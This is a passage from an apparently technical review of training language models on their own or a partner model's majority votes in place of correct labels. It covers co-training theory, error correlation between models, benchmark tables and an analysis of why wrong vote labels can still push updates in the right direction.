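| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.0 | 30.9 | 30.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 41.3 | 43.9 |

Paraphrasing improved the smallest model's score by 2.1 points and made almost no difference to the other two. More surprisingly, training on the model's own votes (the preceding column) brought at least three quarters of the improvement that correct labels brought. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because for methods that later collapsed, Ye and colleagues report the best checkpoint on a labelled validation set, and a developer without labels wouldn't know when to stop training.

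Co-RL, the method of Yang and colleagues, goes further and gives the reference its own weights. Two models answer the same questions, and each trains on the other's majority label. They can start as copies of one model or come from different developers. If the two models are right on a question with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, then in the theory both end up right when

$$p_A + p_B > 1$$

and both end up wrong when the sum is below 1. As an illustration, Yang and colleagues take one model that is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% on the rest, and a second model with the opposite strengths. Trained on their own votes, each ends up right on half of the questions. Trained on each other's votes, both end up right on all of them.

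On the misleading questions in the worked example, the accuracies of two copies of the model sum to only 0.2. Even if a new persona tripled the second copy's accuracy to 30%, the sum would be 0.4 and both copies would end up wrong. To prevent this, the partner would have to be right more than 90% of the time on the questions that mislead the first model.

Cross-training can also do damage. If one model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and its partner 30%, the first would learn the right answer from its own votes, but the two trained together will learn the wrong one.

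Before training anything, Yang and colleagues measured how much the models' errors overlapped on 500 mathematics problems. The middle column uses error consistency, which equals ρ when two sources are equally accurate:

| Partner for Qwen2.5 7B | Error consistency | Both wrong with the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, with a new seed | 0.58 | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.51 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42 | 1.8% |

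The figure for a new seed is well below the 0.9 found for Fermi estimates, probably in part because these models worked through each problem before answering. The last column matters most for training, because rewarding agreement gives full reward when two sources make the same mistake. Using a partner from another model family reduced these shared mistakes by about two thirds.

The main experiment trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested them on seven benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. These are the averages over the four models:

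| Source of the labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 44.0 |
| Own majority | 47.9 |
| Slowly changing copy of the model (Co-rewarding) | 47.5 |
| Model from another family, with one of the two reading paraphrases | 49.8 |
| Correct answers | 48.9 |

In the last two rows, the full method scores higher than training on the correct answers. A partner's votes can't be more accurate than those answers, so the lead must come from something other than better labels, such as chance or the way the training carried over to code and science. Differences of one or two points elsewhere in the table could have similar causes.

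The intermediate steps are more relevant to variants. Training two copies of one model separately worked better than training a model on its own votes. Using a partner from another family worked better still, and adding paraphrases worked best. By the end of training, the partners' majority answers in these three setups agreed on 80%, 68% and 60% of problems, respectively. Across the twelve runs, less agreement went with a larger gain over self-voting, with a correlation of 0.88. But a partner from another family also brings different knowledge, so disagreement alone may not explain the gains.

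The clearer advantage of training models on each other's votes is stability. Self-voting eventually collapsed for both of the larger models. At the end of training, the pair scored about 22 points higher on a standard mathematics test when trained on each other's votes than when each model was trained on its own.

A reference model with separate weights can help even when it is weaker than the model being trained. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 54.9 after training on its own votes and 55.8 after training on labels from Qwen2.5 3B, whose own average was only 42.1. When the two models trained each other, the 7B model reached 57.4. The combined vote of two models that had trained each other scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher than the combined vote of two self-trained models with the same budgets for training and answering.

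Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, used agreement among independently trained models to decide which solutions to keep for fine-tuning. For models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, this produced most of the gain that correct labels did. Liu also found that errors correlated at 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models from one family and 0.47 between models from different families. In a test of picking the best of twelve answers to 30 competition problems, selecting by agreement among different models was correct 57% of the time, compared with 37% for self-consistency. This advantage may not fully carry over to training, because a wrong label can do less damage there than in a vote.

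### Why wrong labels can still move a model the right way

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, from October 2026, makes this argument in detail. A training step adds up the weight changes computed from many questions and applies the total to one set of weights. With 64 or more questions in a batch, less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a question came from that question's own label, and the effect of the other questions usually outweighed that of a wrong label. In the first batch for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, 76 questions had some right answers but a wrong majority answer. The update based on majority answers still made right answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

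The effect of errors on training depends on whether errors on different questions push the weights in the same direction. A hundred equal pushes add up to a hundred times one push if they share a direction, but only about ten times if their directions are unrelated. Correct labels share a direction, so as the batch grows, their total outgrows that of unrelated errors.

The paper writes the update from majority labels as

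$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{correct}} + E_{\perp}$$

where $G_{\text{correct}}$ is the update from correct labels, β is the share of it that the votes fail to deliver, and $E_{\perp}$ is the part that points elsewhere. If each reward is flipped at random with probability ε, the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{correct}}$. This is the factor $2q-1$ again, with $q = 1-\varepsilon$, so scattered errors make the step smaller without turning it.

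An experiment on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separated the number of errors from their pattern. It flipped some of the correct rewards either at random or by a rule that penalized the longest right answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. The table shows how closely the expected update matched the direction from correct labels, where 1 is a perfect match (sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1) and a negative number points away:

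| Rewards flipped | At random | By length of answer |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority labels behaved like the random flips. On all five models tested (1.7 to 8 billion parameters), the expected update from majority labels pointed in the same direction as the update from correct labels, within the margin of error.

This result means that, for training, it matters whether errors are shared across questions, not only across draws. If every draw of a model answers \$96 to the shop problem, the draws can't check one another on that question. But if the model gets its other problems wrong for unrelated reasons, the \$96 label has little effect on the overall update. The earlier calculation treated each question as if the model trained on it alone, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

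Improvement can then spread to questions on which the vote was wrong. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult held-out problems. After 20 steps of training on its own votes, the majority was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), in which a model learns to imitate the answers it gives after seeing the consensus, also reports more accurate majority votes on benchmarks with room to improve. After training, its model solved some problems that it had failed in all 32 attempts before training.

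Training on correct labels still worked better over a full run. On 500 mathematics problems, 20 steps of training on votes raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from correct labels. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% with correct labels. Training on votes therefore mainly made a single answer nearly as accurate as a vote, as in the worked example, and improved the vote itself only a little.

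Early signs of drift also appeared. At the start, answers matched the vote 9 percentage points more often than they were correct. By step 20 this gap had grown to 15 points, while it hardly changed in the run with correct labels. Errors from successive steps also tended slightly to point the same way. These runs lasted 26 steps, which is too few to rule out the collapse that Ye and colleagues and Yang and colleagues saw in longer training. They also used a single Qwen model, and other researchers have found that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

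The reply depends on errors being specific to individual questions, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* predicts that it will fail for widespread misconceptions and for questions that training revisits many times. Some variants would break this condition by design. A "lenient" judge that overlooks small errors makes the same kind of mistake on every item, much like the rule based on length. As a training reference, it could do more harm than a judge that makes more errors but has no consistent bias.

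Training on agreement can't correct an isolated false fact. If a model always gives the wrong year for a treaty, that year becomes the training label. The label will hardly disturb training on other questions, but those questions don't contain the right year either. The evidence that wrong votes can still produce useful updates comes from mathematics, where practice on one problem can teach a method that solves another.
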